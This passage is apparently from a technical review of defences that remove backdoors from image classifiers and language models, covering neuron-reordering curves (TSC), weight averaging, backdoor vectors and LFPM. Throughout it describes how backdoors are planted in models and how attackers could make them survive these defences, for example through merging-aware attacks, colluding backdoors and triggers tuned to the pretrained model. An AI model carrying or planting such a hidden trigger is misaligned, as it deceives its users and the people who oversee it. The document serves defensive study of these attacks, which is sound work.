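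TSC first uses this procedure in reverse. It compares the backdoored model with a copy of itself and reorders the copy's neurons to maximize the distance between the two, so each neuron in the copy takes the place of one that responds very differently. The Hungarian algorithm also solves this version.

A copy of the network with its neurons reordered may lie in a region that no low-loss curve from the original reaches. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) shows that, for a family of linear networks, the zero-loss solutions form separate pieces and reordering neurons can move a network from one to another. In a nonlinear network, a curve along which the backdoor works might still connect the copy to the original.

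### The two curves

Each round of TSC begins with the current model, which is the backdoored model in round one, and has five steps:

1. Copy the model and reorder the copy's neurons to be as misaligned as possible with the original on clean images.
2. Train a Bezier curve between the model and its copy on the clean images, and take the network at $t=0.4$.
3. Reorder that network's neurons to match the current model as closely as possible.
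4. Train another curve from the current model to the realigned network, and again take the network at $t=0.4$.
5. Fine-tune the result for five epochs and use it as the current model in the next round.

For ordinary classifiers, Peng and colleagues use three rounds and train every curve for 200 epochs.

Training in step 2 raises the loss on triggered images along much of the curve. The two ends are the same function, so the loss is roughly symmetric about the middle. Loss on clean images also rises, by more than it does in MCR, so the network at $t=0.4$ has lost some accuracy on clean images along with the backdoor.

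The curve in step 4 recovers that accuracy. It starts from a model that classifies clean images well, and loss on triggered images rises gradually as the curve approaches the realigned network. At $t=0.4$, clean loss is lower than in the network from step 2. However, the repaired model is also closer to the model in which the backdoor worked, and Peng and colleagues found that a single round was often not enough.

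The two-neuron example shows why several rounds can help. Suppose the curves are left untrained as straight lines. The network from step 2 is then 60% original and 40% swapped copy, and its neurons are already in the best order. Step 4 mixes it with the original again, which leaves 16% of the swapped copy. A triggered negative input scores 1.9 in this network, so the backdoor still works. The score falls to 0.5 after two rounds and −0.3 after three.

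The backdoor has then stopped working, but a classifier that ignored the trigger would give the same input a score of −2. In this example, an attacker could easily push the model's score back across the threshold after TSC. In a real network, training on clean data could make this easier or harder.

### What the theorem proves

Peng and colleagues support TSC with a theorem about two curves that start from the same network A, one ending at B and the other at C. They write a curve as

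$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_A + t\,\theta_B + 2t(1-t)\,\tilde\theta,$$

where $\tilde\theta$ describes how far the curve bends away from the straight line. The theorem assumes the following:

- On the dataset in question, C's activations are at least as far from A's as B's are, in every layer.
- B and C have weights of the same overall size in each layer, and so do the bends of the two curves.
- The activation function and the loss are Lipschitz continuous, which means that a change in their input can change their output by at most a fixed multiple.
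- All three networks already fit the data well.

It concludes that the average loss along each curve has an upper bound, and that this bound is at least as high for the curve to C as for the curve to B, because C, the misaligned copy, is further from A than B, the aligned one.

This doesn't establish that its curve has the higher loss. If the upper bounds are 5 and 50, the actual losses could be 4 and 3. Peng and colleagues say in the abstract that they prove TSC "amplifies the loss on poisoned samples", but the theorem only shows that one bound is higher than the other. Tatro and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for aligned and unaligned networks. They bounded the two losses separately because the nonlinear activation function makes them hard to compare directly.

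The bounds may also be very loose. The proof bounds the difference in activations in the first layer, then carries that bound through the network, multiplying it by the size of the weights at each layer. If every layer of an 18-layer network doubled the overestimate, the final bound would be about 260,000 times too high. A higher bound for one curve is therefore weak evidence that its loss is higher.

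Some of the assumptions are less of a problem than they look. TSC chooses the order of the neurons using clean images, while the argument about the backdoor concerns triggered ones. An unpermuted copy has the same activations as the original on every dataset, though, so any reordered copy is at least as far from the original on triggered images too. The argument also assumes that the two curves bend by the same amount, which is unlikely. A curve between similar models hardly needs to bend, whereas one between misaligned models may have to bend a lot. A larger bend raises the bound further, so the misaligned models would still have the higher bound.

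A more serious limitation is that the theorem applies equally to clean and triggered images. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment also raises the bound on clean loss, which is why they add the second curve. The theorem therefore can't explain why the backdoor disappears while ordinary accuracy recovers. As with MCR, that difference must come from the training on clean images.

Misalignment need not reduce accuracy much when networks are very wide. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) averaged the weights of separately trained networks without matching their neurons. For a ResNet-20 with 32 times its usual width, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only about 2.7 percentage points. Randomly reordering the neurons before averaging didn't cause a substantial loss either.

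Ito and colleagues found that the averaged network behaves much like a combination of the two originals. In layer $\ell$, its output is close to the sum of their outputs multiplied by $(1/2)^\ell$. This shrinks the final scores without changing which class has the highest one, so accuracy stays high. The loss can still rise, and they found that it came close to the originals' level only after they rescaled the scores. If the same held for a backdoored network and its misaligned copy, their average would assign a triggered image to the attacker's class, as both of them do. Clean accuracy along the line would already be high. If training on clean images then mainly restored the scale of the scores, the backdoor would survive and TSC would fail, as MCR often does. Ito and colleagues didn't study backdoors or copies of a single network, but testing TSC on much wider networks would be worthwhile.

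### Results on image classifiers

Peng and colleagues gave every defence 5% of the clean training images, as in their re-test of MCR. They counted a defence as successful if it brought the attack success rate below 15%. TSC succeeded against every attack they tried on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. The table compares TSC with FT-SAM and SAU, listing clean accuracy and then attack success rate, in percent.

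| Data and attack (share poisoned) | No defence | FT-SAM | SAU | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Blended (1%) | 93.8 / 94.9 | 93.0 / 49.4 | 90.0 / 36.2 | 91.1 / 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus (5%) | 93.7 / 90.9 | 93.2 / 27.9 | 90.7 / 1.6 | 91.4 / 14.5 |
| CIFAR-10, SBL-BadNet (5%) | 90.8 / 93.5 | 92.2 / 60.0 | 91.3 / 0.6 | 91.0 / 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, SAPA (1%) | 94.0 / 100.0 | 93.1 / 79.8 | 91.8 / 2.0 | 90.4 / 7.4 |
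| ImageNet100, Blended (0.5%) | 84.4 / 94.3 | 83.4 / 75.4 | 73.8 / 3.7 | 76.6 / 12.6 |
| ImageNet100, SBL-Blended (1%) | 72.7 / 99.2 | 83.9 / 92.7 | 76.8 / 39.3 | 77.2 / 8.9 |

TSC's strength is its consistency. SAU often left a lower attack success rate, but it sometimes failed badly or sharply reduced clean accuracy, to 65.4% for a BadNet model on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues also used the same TSC settings for every attack on ordinary classifiers, as a defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to. But they chose those settings partly from results on the same CIFAR-10 attacks, so TSC could perform somewhat worse on an unfamiliar attack.

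The 15% threshold makes TSC look more effective than it was. In nine of the 86 combinations of dataset, attack and poisoning rate, TSC left the attack success rate between 10% and 15%. Blended was the hardest attack overall, and its success rate after TSC was still 12.46% on CIFAR-10 at 1% poisoning and 12.63% on ImageNet100 at 0.5%.

A fixed threshold is also more lenient when there are more classes. The repaired Blended model on ImageNet100 misclassifies about 23% of ordinary images. If those errors were spread evenly over the 99 wrong classes, each class would receive about 0.2% of the images. The attack success rate of 12.63% is over fifty times as high, so the trigger probably still has a considerable effect. With a threshold of 10%, Peng and colleagues would have counted this defence as a failure.

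It also lowered clean accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%. On an ImageNet100 model that had never had a backdoor, TSC lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points, from 84.3% to 81.4%. A defender might lose more than that on a backdoored model. The loss doesn't closely follow the strength of the backdoor. A SIG model whose trigger worked only 16% of the time before the repair lost 7 points.

SBL and SAPA produce backdoors in flat regions, where short fine-tuning tends to leave them intact. TSC worked far better against them than FT-SAM or MCR did. This makes sense if reordering neurons moves the other endpoint well outside the flat region, however flat it is.

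For SBL-Blended on ImageNet100, clean accuracy rises from 72.7% to 77.2% after TSC because the method trains on clean data. The attack had left the original model unusually inaccurate, and other methods that trained on the same clean images raised its accuracy to about 83% or 84%, though they left the backdoor in place. TSC's clean accuracy is therefore several points lower than training on those images can achieve.

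The results also provide some evidence that misalignment itself matters. In the SSBA experiment, TSC's first curve and MCR's curve were trained for the same number of epochs, but the attack success rate fell faster along TSC's. The full comparison is less equal, because TSC trains six curves over three rounds and MCR trains one. Repeating MCR for as many epochs as TSC, without reordering neurons, would show how much of the final difference comes from the extra training.

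### Models that learn without class labels

TSC can use whatever loss the original training used, so it doesn't need class labels. Peng and colleagues tested it on SimCLR, which trains an image encoder to give similar features to altered versions of the same image. A user then trains a simple classifier on those features. They used the BadEncoder attack, which makes the features of any triggered image resemble those of the attacker's target class.

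They used two rounds and took the networks at $t=0.25$. Over six combinations of encoder and task, TSC reduced the attack success rate from about 99% to at most 10.3%. MCR left it at 65.6% and 34.2% on the two combinations that involved reading house numbers, but did well on the other four, so the more elaborate TSC was unnecessary in some cases. For an ImageNet encoder used to recognise everyday objects, the attack success rate was 2.1% with MCR and 3.1% with TSC, and the clean accuracy was 90.2% with MCR and 87.0% with TSC.

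The contrast was much sharper for CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The defender used all of MS-COCO, a set of about 120,000 captioned images. The table shows results when the model chose the best caption for each image without further training. After MCR, the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time on all five tasks.

| Task | Clean accuracy before (%) | After MCR (%) | After TSC (%) | Attack success after TSC (%) |
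|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 94.1 | 91.5 | 90.3 | 0.9 |
| Pascal VOC 2007 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 75.1 | 1.5 |
| Food101 | 67.7 | 66.5 | 61.7 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.0 | 62.5 | 41.6 | 1.3 |
| German traffic signs | 29.9 | 24.7 | 17.2 | 2.0 |

TSC removed the backdoor each time, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 28 points. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model lost features that are rare in MS-COCO, whose pictures are much more like those in Pascal VOC than those in CIFAR-10. This loss is a serious drawback for a general-purpose model, because a defender would need clean data covering everything users might want the model to do. The CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign results appear only in an appendix, not in the paper's main comparison.

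### An attacker who prepares for TSC

Peng and colleagues also designed an attack against their own method. The attacker makes a misaligned copy of a backdoored model and trains a curve between the two on a mixture of clean and poisoned images, allowing both ends of the curve to move. The backdoor then works everywhere along the curve, and the attacker releases the model at one end.

TSC still brought the attack success rate below 8% for all eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and below 10% on ImageNet100. On CIFAR-10, it even removed the prepared Blended backdoor more thoroughly than the ordinary one, leaving an attack success rate of 7.3% instead of 10.5%.

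Plots of the loss for the prepared BadNet model suggest why. The attacker's curve stays in a region where the backdoor works, but the defender's curve takes a different route. The defender trains only on clean images and may also find a different misaligned neuron order, since many orders can be about equally good.

This is only modest evidence of security, because the attacker prepares a single curve to a single copy. A stronger attack could train over many random orders at once, or simulate the defender's clean training and penalise any loss of the backdoor. An attacker who chooses the architecture could also try a very wide network. The Narcissus result, the weakest in the main tests, suggests that an attacker could also make the trigger rely on the same features as ordinary classification, so that restoring clean accuracy also restores the response to the trigger.

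### Running time and the missing retuning test

Peng and colleagues don't report how long TSC takes, only that they ran their experiments on a server with four V100 graphics processors. Their settings suggest that training six curves for 200 epochs each on 5% of the data takes roughly as much computation as 60 passes through the full training set. The original CIFAR-10 models took 100 passes, so the repair needs more than half as much training as the model itself, and six times as much as MCR. Finding the neuron orders adds little to this.

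More importantly, the paper and its appendices include no retuning test or other attempt to reactivate a backdoor after purification, so it is unclear whether the backdoor can come back. The experiments measure only clean accuracy and attack success rate, so it is also unclear how often the repaired models classify triggered images correctly.

TSC moves models out of regions where fine-tuning and MCR remain stuck, and three rounds might move them far enough to make the backdoor slow to return. But every round ends at $t=0.4$ on a curve that starts from the current model, and the training does not teach the network to ignore the trigger, so the backdoor could also return quickly. Like TSC, SAU had low attack success rates before retuning, yet its backdoors returned most strongly of the four practical methods in the ten-attack re-test.

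Before tracing the backdoor-connected path of a TSC model, one should align the model with the original backdoored model using the Hungarian algorithm, because repeated reordering and training may leave their neurons in different orders. Retuning is the simpler test to run first because it needs no alignment.

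## Removing backdoors by merging several models

MCR and TSC both train a curve on clean data to reach a repaired model, whereas merging needs no training. The defender collects several models that different people have fine-tuned from the same pretrained model and averages their weights. Many developers already do this to combine the models' skills, so removing a backdoor this way would take them no extra work.

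The average of two models is the midpoint of the straight line between them, and the average of several is a point in the region they enclose. The averaged model usually works well on ordinary inputs, because there tends to be no high-loss barrier between models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) relies on this to blend an instruction-following language model with a version trained to reason.

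### Task vectors and dilution

A task vector is the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. For a model with weights $W_i$, fine-tuned from pretrained weights $W_{\text{pre}}$, it is

$$\Delta_i = W_i - W_{\text{pre}}.$$

A merged model adds a weighted sum of these changes to the pretrained weights:

$$W = W_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \Delta_i.$$

With $n$ models and every $\lambda_i$ equal to $1/n$, this is the plain average of their weights.

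Suppose the pretrained version of the two-weight classifier has both weights at zero. Fine-tuning produces one backdoored model with $w_c = 2$ and $w_b = 6$, and three clean models with $w_c = 2$ and $w_b = 0$. The average of all four has $w_c = 2$ and $w_b = 1.5$. The clean weight is unchanged because all four models have the same value for it. The trigger weight has fallen to a quarter of its original value, which is below the threshold of 2, so the backdoor fails. With only one clean model, the trigger weight would be 3 and the backdoor would still work. A backdoor with a trigger weight of 10 would survive the four-model average, at 2.5.

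Dilution helps only if it weakens the backdoor more than the task. The model misclassifies a triggered negative input whenever $w_b$ exceeds $w_c$. If the three other models had learned unrelated tasks and left both weights at zero, the average would have $w_c = 0.5$ and $w_b = 1.5$, and the backdoor would still work.

The successful four-model average is the same model as the weakly purified classifier from earlier, which quickly regained its backdoor when retrained. Merging can therefore leave traces of the backdoor, which shrink only as more models are merged.

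### Weight averaging in text classifiers

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, proposed weight averaging as a defence for language models. Most of their experiments used BERT-Base, a small language model, fine-tuned as a classifier. The tasks were judging film reviews, spotting offensive posts, sorting news by topic and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. They poisoned 20% of the training examples with one of five attacks:

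- BadNet inserts rare strings such as "cf" or "tq".
- InsertSent inserts a fixed sentence.
- Syntactic rewrites the text with an unusual sentence structure.
- LWS replaces words with chosen synonyms.
- BITE adds words that the poisoned data associates with the target class.

One experiment averaged a backdoored film-review model with clean models trained on reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon. The table shows attack success rates in percent, and any range covers the different choices of clean models.

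| Attack | Backdoored model | With one clean model | With two | With three | Never backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100 | 78.0–99.5 | 22.3–53.8 | 13.1 | 8.6 |
| InsertSent | 100 | 23.9–99.4 | 6.2–30.5 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Syntactic | 95.7 | 55.6–83.9 | 35.6–46.0 | 30.1 | 16.8 |
| LWS | 97.9 | 68.8–89.9 | 44.7–62.0 | 36.9 | 21.5 |
| BITE | 81.5 | 52.2–64.3 | 45.6–50.5 | 42.9 | 41.4 |

Merging the backdoored model with three clean ones, which cut its share to a quarter, was nearly enough to remove the BadNet, InsertSent and BITE backdoors, but not the Syntactic and LWS ones. Clean accuracy stayed at about 91%, one or two percentage points below the original models. The last column matters because the task has only two classes, so every triggered review that a model misclassifies counts as a success for the attacker, even if the model has no backdoor. BITE's rewording misleads such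 a model 41.4% of the time.

The result also depended on which model was merged in. When the model with the InsertSent backdoor was averaged with the IMDB model alone, the backdoor still worked 99.4% of the time, but with the Amazon model alone it worked 23.9% of the time. If averaging simply diluted the backdoor, the two rates should be the same. They may differ because some models move further from the pretrained weights than others and so pull the average further. Consistent with this, when Arora and colleagues averaged a backdoored model trained for nine epochs with a clean one trained for three, the attack success rate was 67.3%, well above that of other combinations.

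The defence also works when no clean model is available. Arora and colleagues averaged five backdoored film-review models, one for each attack. BadNet's success rate fell to 17.3% and InsertSent's to 4.0%. Averaging each backdoored model with a single clean one gave success rates of 59.3% and 34.7%. Merging the five backdoored models worked better because each made up one fifth of the average instead of one half. The backdoors did not reinforce one another even though they all had the same target class, at least with triggers as different as these.

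If several models share the same backdoor, averaging dilutes it less. In the four-model example, a second model with $w_b = 6$ would raise the average to 3, and the backdoor would work again. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) reports that when attackers collude, averaging performs as if there were fewer models. It proposes building a model from whole modules of different source models, to break up the connections that a backdoor needs.

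Merging a clean model with the five compromised ones gave an average attack success rate of 2.8% on news topics, close to the 2.1% for a model that was never backdoored. The gap was larger on the question task (26.5% against 15.4%), so some of the triggers probably still had an effect there. More elaborate merging rules did no better than plain averaging on film reviews. The defence also worked on Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, generative models used here as classifiers, where BadNet's success rate on film reviews fell to 7.0% and 5.0%.

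Arora and colleagues did not retune the merged models. A good control would merge the same models but replace the backdoored one with a clean version, so that the two merges would differ only in the diluted backdoor.

### When a backdoor survives the merge

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, isolate the part of a task vector that carries the backdoor. A backdoor vector is the difference between a backdoored model and a clean model fine-tuned on the same task:

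$$B = W_{\text{backdoored}} - W_{\text{clean}}.$$

They used CLIP image models and distinguished two kinds of trigger. An injected trigger is a fixed pattern that has no special effect on the pretrained model. An inherent trigger is a pattern that the attacker has optimised to mislead the pretrained model. Every model fine-tuned from that pretrained model is likely to share the weakness, so averaging in clean models doesn't fully dilute the backdoor. Suppose the pretrained two-weight classifier has a trigger weight of 1.5, and fine-tuning on clean data leaves it there. Averaging three clean models with a backdoored one whose trigger weight is 6 then gives about 2.6, and the backdoor survives.

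Pawlak and colleagues merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones for the same task. BadNets uses an injected trigger, and BadMerging, an attack designed for merged models, uses an inherent one. The table gives attack success rates after merging, in percent.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| BadNets, five vectors combined | 12.2 | 29.5 |
| BadMerging | 27.3 | 84.0 |
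| BadMerging, five vectors combined | 97.2 | 100.0 |

For the combined attacks, they added five backdoor vectors and kept only the weights that all five changed in the same direction. Keeping the same number of weights at random helped far less, with 35.9% for BadMerging on CIFAR-100. They attribute the difference to the agreement in direction, but the size of the changes probably matters too. Where all five changes agree, their sum is five times their average, so a tenth of the sum is still half the size of the change in an ordinary backdoor vector.

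Backdoors from different models can also reinforce one another. Adding a second backdoor vector strengthened the first attack considerably when the two differed in random seed or patch position, and less when they differed in target class or task. The BadMerging vectors were also more alike than the BadNets vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.60 to 0.72 compared with 0.39 to 0.47. The favourable result with five compromised text classifiers may therefore not hold if attackers exploit the same weakness in the pretrained model.

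Merging models for different tasks gives less protection. On CIFAR-100, the BadMerging attack succeeded 34.9% of the time after a merge with five clean models for the same task, but 99.9% of the time after a merge with five for other tasks. Pawlak and colleagues attribute this to the task vectors being nearly at right angles to each other, so the other models interfere little with the backdoor. BadNets succeeded only 2.0% of the time after a merge with models for other tasks, so unrelated models can still be enough to remove a backdoor with a simple trigger.

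Injection BV Subtraction (IBVS) is a defence that trains a backdoor with a plain white square as its trigger, then subtracts that backdoor's vector from the merged model in the hope that it overlaps with the unknown backdoor's vector. In its stronger setting, IBVS lowered BadMerging's success rate on ImageNet100 from 84.0% to 50.7% and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Linear Feature Path Minimization

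Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), from Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, trains an extra model whose purpose is to counteract the backdoor, then merges it with the compromised merged model. It rests on an assumption called cross-task linearity. If one blends the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same start, the features of the blended network should be close to the same blend of the two models' features:

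$$f\big((1-\alpha)W_i + \alpha W_j\big) \approx (1-\alpha) f(W_i) + \alpha f(W_j).$$

The assumption holds exactly if the features depend linearly on the weights. Otherwise the error is at most

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|W_j - W_i\|^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ limits the curvature of $f$ along the line. Take a feature that is the product of two weights, both 2 in one model and both 0 in the other. At the midpoint the product is 1, but the average of the two features is 2. The error of 1 is exactly the limit that the formula gives.

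The defender has the merged model $W_m$ and a set of clean images, but doesn't know which of the original models had a backdoor. LFPM then works as follows:

1. Find 16 directions in the 512-dimensional feature space that the merged model doesn't need for its correct answers. BTI-DBF's mask uses a similar idea.
2. Learn a small addition to the input, called a visual prompt, that strongly changes the features in those directions and leaves the rest alone. This serves as the imitation trigger.
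3. Train the anti-backdoor model $W_a$, starting from the pretrained weights, to classify images correctly with and without the prompt.
4. Continue the training on blends of the features of $W_m$ and $W_a$, while varying the prompt to make the task as hard as possible.
5. Merge the two models.

Step 4 averages the loss over points on the path:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i L\Big(h\big((1-t_i)\,g(x';W_m) + t_i\,g(x';W_a)\big),\,y\Big),$$

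where $x'$ is an image with the prompt, $y$ its correct class, $g$ the part of the network that computes features, and $h$ the final layer. Because of cross-task linearity, LFPM can blend features here and doesn't have to build a blended network at every point. It also adds a tenth of the gradient with respect to $W_m$ to each update of $W_a$. Path-Aware Minimization similarly uses gradients from nearer the backdoored model.

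If $\Delta_m$ and $\Delta_a$ are the task vectors of the merged and anti-backdoor models, the final model is

$$W' = W_{\text{pre}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_m + \alpha\,\Delta_a.$$

This is a point on the straight line from $W_m$ to $W_a$.

The theory covers only part of the line. After training, cross-task linearity held only from about $\alpha = 0.6$ to 1, so Zhu, Hu and colleagues averaged the loss only between 0.9 and 1. But for BadMerging they used the model at $\alpha = 0.5$, outside both ranges. That model's good results are an empirical finding that the linear approximation doesn't explain.

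The tests of LFPM used CLIP models merged from six image tasks, with 10,000 ImageNet photographs as the clean data. The prepared attack is a version of BadMerging designed with LFPM in mind. LoBAM is an attack that takes less compute because it trains only small add-on matrices, and it then multiplies the backdoor vector by four. The table gives average clean accuracy and then attack success rate on the target task, both in percent.

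| Method | BadMerging | Prepared attack | LoBAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6 / 98.4 | 62.7 / 100.0 | 58.4 / 86.1 |
| IBVS | 42.9 / 64.2 | 44.0 / 80.1 | 38.8 / 8.6 |
| SAU | 47.0 / 63.0 | 54.9 / 99.2 | 49.2 / 7.3 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 40.6 / 10.0 | 41.1 / 32.3 | 53.7 / 3.2 |
| PAM | 46.7 / 4.4 | 49.1 / 18.1 | 52.2 / 3.1 |
| LFPM | 58.7 / 0.5 | 57.1 / 2.4 | 54.5 / 3.8 |

LFPM was clearly best against both versions of BadMerging, but about level with PAM against LoBAM. PAM and sharpness-aware minimisation used LFPM's prompts here, so these figures don't show how well PAM works with its usual trigger reconstruction. LFPM's higher clean accuracy may come partly from its final merge, which keeps half of the original merged model. If the other methods' models were not merged with the original in this way, doing so might have recovered some of their accuracy too.

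In a merge with two compromised models, LFPM lowered the average attack success rate on the two target tasks from 91.9% to 5.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 69.0% to 67.7%. The added gradient and the training on blended features contributed most to removing the backdoors. Without them, BadMerging's success rate was 39.9% instead of 1.1%.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues also measured the backdoor along the whole line from the merged model to each purified one. Their Path-ASR is the area under this curve:

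$$\int_0^1 \text{ASR}(\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

For the two lines in the two-weight classifier, Path-ASR would be 0.89 with weak purification and 0.25 with strong. LFPM had the lowest Path-ASR for both BadMerging and LoBAM, so its backdoors stopped working soonest along the path from the compromised model. But Path-ASR is a single area, so it doesn't show where on the path the change happens, and a model that overshoots, as the strongly purified classifier does, also scores better. The experiments include no retuning test, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ half of each weight still comes from the compromised model.

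### Evidence from generative language models

There is much less evidence that merging removes backdoors from generative language models. Arora and colleagues averaged a backdoored model from a public detection contest with a clean one. The backdoored model wrote a malicious string in 98.5% of its answers to triggered prompts, and the merged model did so in 2.0%. The merged model scored between the two originals on ordinary benchmarks. A second backdoor biased a model's judgements towards positive answers. Merging reduced its success rate from 92% to 18%, close to the clean model's 15%. A third backdoor inserted a brand name into only 3.4% of answers before merging, so its fall to 0.2% is weak evidence.

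A defender who has only one model can train another to merge with it. In *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained an add-on on a small clean dataset and merged it into backdoored versions of GPT2-XL, GPT-J, LLaMA and LLaMA-2. They report attack success rates up to 98% lower on classification and conversation tasks. Their full method also puts contradicting evidence into the prompt, so merging accounts for only part of the reduction.

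Some attacks now target merged language models directly, such as the one in *Merge Hijacking* (2025). *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) tested weight averaging against another such attack. The attack success rate was 91.67% when two models were averaged, above 87% with three and zero with seven. These results are the closest substitute for a path measurement on generative models, but a rough one, because each added model moves the other end of the line. No published study seems to have traced a backdoor-connected path from a backdoored generative model to its purified version, as Min and colleagues did for image classifiers.

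Besides the vision-language experiments by Yang and colleagues, the most informative reactivation tests are in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, where one epoch of retuning restored backdoors after both pruning and projection. After a second epoch, the attack success rate also reached 100% in the base model, which had never had a backdoor, so only the first epoch can be used to distinguish relearning from new learning.

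A model with a benignly trained add-on was harder to backdoor, with an attack success rate of only 41.7% after two epochs. Randomly rotating the add-on's weights preserved their overall size and all their singular values but raised the rate to 100%. The resistance therefore came from the direction of the weight change rather than its size.

This could favour merging over methods that only subtract, since a merge adds what other models have learned. The paper's repair removes the suspicious directions and then adds directions from a benign add-on. After two epochs of retuning, the backdoor worked 43.3% of the time, compared with 100% for methods that only removed directions. The paper did not test ordinary merges of several models, which leave part of the backdoor vector in the weights.
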